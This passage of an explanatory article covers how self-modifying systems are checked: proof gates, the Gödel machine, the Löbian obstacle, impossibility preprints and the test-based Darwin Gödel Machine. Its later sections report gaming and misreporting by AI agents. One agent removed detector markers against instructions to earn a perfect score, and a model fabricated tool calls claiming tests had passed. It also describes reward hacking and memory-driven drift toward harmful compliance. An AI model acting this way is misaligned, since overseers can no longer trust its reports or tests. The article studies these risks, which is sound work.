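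Myreen described their examples as small in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010). Their proofs also showed only that a program gives the right result if it finishes, and did not account for the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of instructions for quick access. After line 2 runs, the cache may still hold the old line 3, so a real processor could produce 6 after all.

Myreen included the cache in his model and proved a whole just-in-time compiler correct. Its input language has eight instructions, and programs in it are short strings such as `=6<4-j0sj0.`, which calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The main invariant is that the machine code in memory matches the program it came from. This holds even in a version that translates each part of the program only when execution reaches it, where the generated code can call the compiler and the compiler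 may then alter the code that called it.

The project took about 4,500 new lines of proof scripts and reused about 8,200. It was feasible because the compiler's fixed translation rules limit the code it can generate. A system that can write any code has no such rules, so its gate has to check each change.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The strictest gate is in a theoretical design called the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

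1. The machine starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms.
2. While the machine works on its task, the search program generates possible rewrites, each with an attempted proof.
3. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the search program.

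In a typical version, utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

```
utility = expected value of  r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(T)
```

The comparison in step 3 is demanding because a machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. If a small improvement now would prevent a larger one later, the machine can't prove it should make the small one. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the original search method.

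The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and the environment. One of his sample hardware axioms states that the number marking the current instruction goes up by one at each step if there is no jump and the number still fits into 64 bits. Someone who forgot the 64-bit condition would repeat the mistake in the binary search proof, and the machine's later proofs would rely on that error.

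The environment is harder to describe than the hardware. Suppose the axioms for a delivery robot imply that floors are always dry. The robot may prove that doubling its top speed increases its reward, rewrite itself, and crash on the first wet floor. The proof would follow from the axioms but fail in the real environment, much as the Ariane 5 engineers' reasoning about horizontal speed held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms describe a set of possible environments instead of one. But a rewrite that helps in most of them may do harm in a few, so the machine may be able to prove fewer rewrites beneficial when the set is larger.

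The reward axioms need the same care. Another of his examples adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input is 11. If a robot could produce that input without doing its job, a rewrite that made it do so could pass the gate.

The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of an improvement exists, humans can't do much either. But programmers regularly adopt useful changes based on tests, without a proof.

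### Trusting a successor's proofs

A further difficulty arises when a rewrite affects the part of the system that demands proofs. Suppose system A acts only when it has proved, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with B, which is faster but follows the same rule. A can't check all of B's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations B will meet. It would have to argue in general terms:

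1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action B takes will be safe.

A can't use T to prove the second statement. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can also prove S. For example, if T is consistent, it can't prove that it will never prove "0 = 1". So A can't use this argument to approve B, even though B follows the same rule as A.

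Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes their subject as agents that will approve building very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles.

A could avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than B does, one that includes the reliability of T as an extra axiom. But B could then approve only a successor with a weaker theory than its own, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proofs, and that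 comes to trust its own later judgments, but their method is far too slow to use.

Some critics of this research proposed simply requiring a proof of safety with every modification. A and B already follow this rule, and the obstacle appears when the system tries to modify the rule itself. The proposal works if people keep the proof checker outside the part of the system that can change. They can then conclude that every version is safe if T is reliable and the checker works, because the first version is safe and each later one comes with a proof in T. People have to believe that T is reliable, but the system doesn't have to prove it. Under this arrangement, the system can't improve its own logic or checker without asking people.

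For an engineer, the obstacle is mainly a reason to keep the gate unchanged. Even an unchanged gate can have bugs. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's checker led it to accept a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false.

### What the impossibility papers prove

Some recent preprints claim that no gate could be good enough. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) claims that a system's safety can be certified to last only if the system has stopped changing what it does.

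The main theorem on self-modification is about an update rule that turns any program into its next version and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no tool can determine, for every program, whether the update leaves its status (safe or unsafe) unchanged. The theorem is correct and, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same status.

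The paper then concludes that no tool can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. One of the paper's own examples shows that this doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it gives an answer for every input. The update keeps the program's behavior on the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. No program is safe after this update, so a tool that always reports "it will become unsafe" is right about every program that was safe before. No tool can determine in every case whether a program was safe before the update, but the paper's conclusion is only about programs already known to be safe.

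A system can also keep changing forever and still be provably safe. Suppose version n of a program always prints the number n, and each update replaces n with n + 1. If the first version prints 0, no version ever prints a negative number. This holds even if the same update rule would break another program.

Another theorem states that for any checker that looks only at a program's behavior on a finite set of inputs, some changing system passes every check but always misbehaves on another input. This is true, but it limits testing, not proof. The paper also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor's reliability can't be certified either. But its theorem assumes that the supervisor also rewrites itself, which a fixed proof checker doesn't do.

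A second preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), has a similar gap between what it proves and what it concludes, though it isn't about self-modification. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, when n is large enough, a fixed formal system can't prove the combined statement "this behavior follows the policy and its complexity is greater than n". He concludes that some behaviors follow the policy but can't be certified.

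But only the part of the claim about complexity has to be unprovable, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. Suppose an output is a million random digits followed by a 0, and the policy is that the number must be even. Anyone can prove that the number is even from its last digit, although nobody can prove that the digits have no short description. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, but if his conclusion were right, this would be impossible for the outputs he has in mind.

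Rice's theorem rules out an automatic check that accepts every safe change and rejects every unsafe one. A check can still reject every unsafe change by accepting only those that come with a proof of safety, but it will also reject some safe ones.

### Rewriting after a test

Most self-rewriting systems built so far use tests instead of proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine's idea before powerful language models arrived. The best-known attempt since then is the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the proof requirement because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, an extra testing tool sounds useful but may confuse a model that isn't used to it.

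Their system modifies a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examines the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes the feature into a copy of its code.
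3. The new agent tries ten tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
4. Otherwise the new agent joins the archive, and the system tests it on more tasks if it does well.

An agent can join the archive with a lower score than its parent, since a change that doesn't help immediately may lead to a better one later. Only the code around the language model changes, while the model's weights and the rules for choosing and scoring agents stay fixed. After 80 rounds, the agents had gained more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

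Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The SWE-bench figures come from part of that benchmark:

| Benchmark and conditions | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
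| The same agents with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the agents improved at programming in general, because the system had never used those tasks to choose among agents. But agents chosen for their results on Polyglot improved only a little on SWE-bench, so part of what they learned was specific to one kind of task.

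Later systems differ in how much they leave fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score alone. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem, so it may use a new tool before anybody has tested it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can even modify the procedure they use to make modifications. The more of itself a system can change, the less an assessor learns from examining the original version.

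### A perfect score without the repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to correct a fault in the coding agent. When the agent's record of past work grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and its result as plain text. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record at every real tool call. The model tended to copy these markers when it invented a call, so the researchers could identify fake calls by looking for markers in the model's own text. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding fake calls, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model.

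After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 and had partly solved the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the markers from the record, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. But the markers were in the part of the code that the agents could rewrite. Anyone assessing such a system therefore has to find out whether it can change anything the test relies on, including log files and the programs that write them.

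Tests can also be wrong without any interference. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A gate that uses such tests may discard a good change, or favor an agent that has learned to write what they require.

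The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes the scores a less reliable measure of ability, but it can't easily explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole gain, since the original and evolved agents used the same model.

### How small risks and lucky scores add up

Even a careful gate lets some bugs through. Zhang and colleagues published the code of an editing tool that one of their agents had written for itself. The tool's purpose was to change small pieces of a file and leave unrelated code alone. But it replaces every occurrence of the text it is given, so a request to change 42 to 100 also turns 1420 into 11000. The agent wrote tests for the tool, but the file in those tests contains 42 only once, so they can't reveal the bug. (In another branch of the archive, an agent wrote a tool that makes a replacement only if the text occurs exactly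 once.)

Suppose each accepted change has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden bug, independently of the others. After 100 changes:

```
chance that none has a bug:         0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
chance that at least one has one:   1 − 0.37 = 0.63
```

The gate could let through a bug in only about one accepted change in 2,000 if the total risk over 100 changes is to stay at 5 percent. By the 3/r rule, showing that a gate is this good would mean examining about 6,000 accepted changes and finding no bugs. The calculation ignores the possibility that a later rewrite removes an earlier bug, or that an earlier bug causes new ones. The second possibility is a particular danger here because an agent with a faulty editing tool uses that tool to write its next version.

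A second problem comes from choosing the winner by its score. Suppose a system produces 1,000 variants that are all equally good, and each has a 50 percent chance of solving any given task. On 100 tasks, the average score is 50, but individual scores vary by chance:

```
typical variation:   √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks
best of 1,000:       50 + 3.24 × 5 ≈ 66 tasks
```

The highest of 1,000 random values from a bell curve is usually about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The system would therefore report an improvement from 50 to 66 percent even though nothing had improved. The winner would solve only about 50 of 100 new tasks.

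Luck on this scale can't account for the main result of the Darwin Gödel Machine. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20 percent and tried 60 tasks, the best would score about 33 percent by chance, well short of the 50 percent that the system's best agent reached. But the Polyglot results suggest some luck. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks that the system had used to choose it, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both, with 14.0 and 14.2 percent. An assessor should ask for the score on tasks that weren't used in the selection.

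### Agents that edit their memory and tools

Many agents change themselves in more modest ways, by saving notes, writing reusable tools, or revising their own instructions. These changes can alter behavior that nobody meant to change. For example, if a customer-service agent saves a note that customers who got refunds gave it high ratings, it may start offering refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, and its average rating will go up.

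*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined such side effects in agents that changed their model's weights, their memory, their tools or the order of their work. They appeared even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that had accumulated memories could become less safe, for example by complying with harmful requests they would earlier have refused. Agents that created or reused tools sometimes introduced security holes. The researchers set up these experiments to look for harm, so the results show that it can occur but not how often it does in ordinary use.

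Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behavior in their agents. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change so that people could trace a problem and go back to an earlier version. These precautions limit the damage a bad change can do, but somebody still has to notice that the change is bad. As with retraining, a team has to test more than the skill it is trying to improve, and here it also has to keep those tests where the agent can't edit them.
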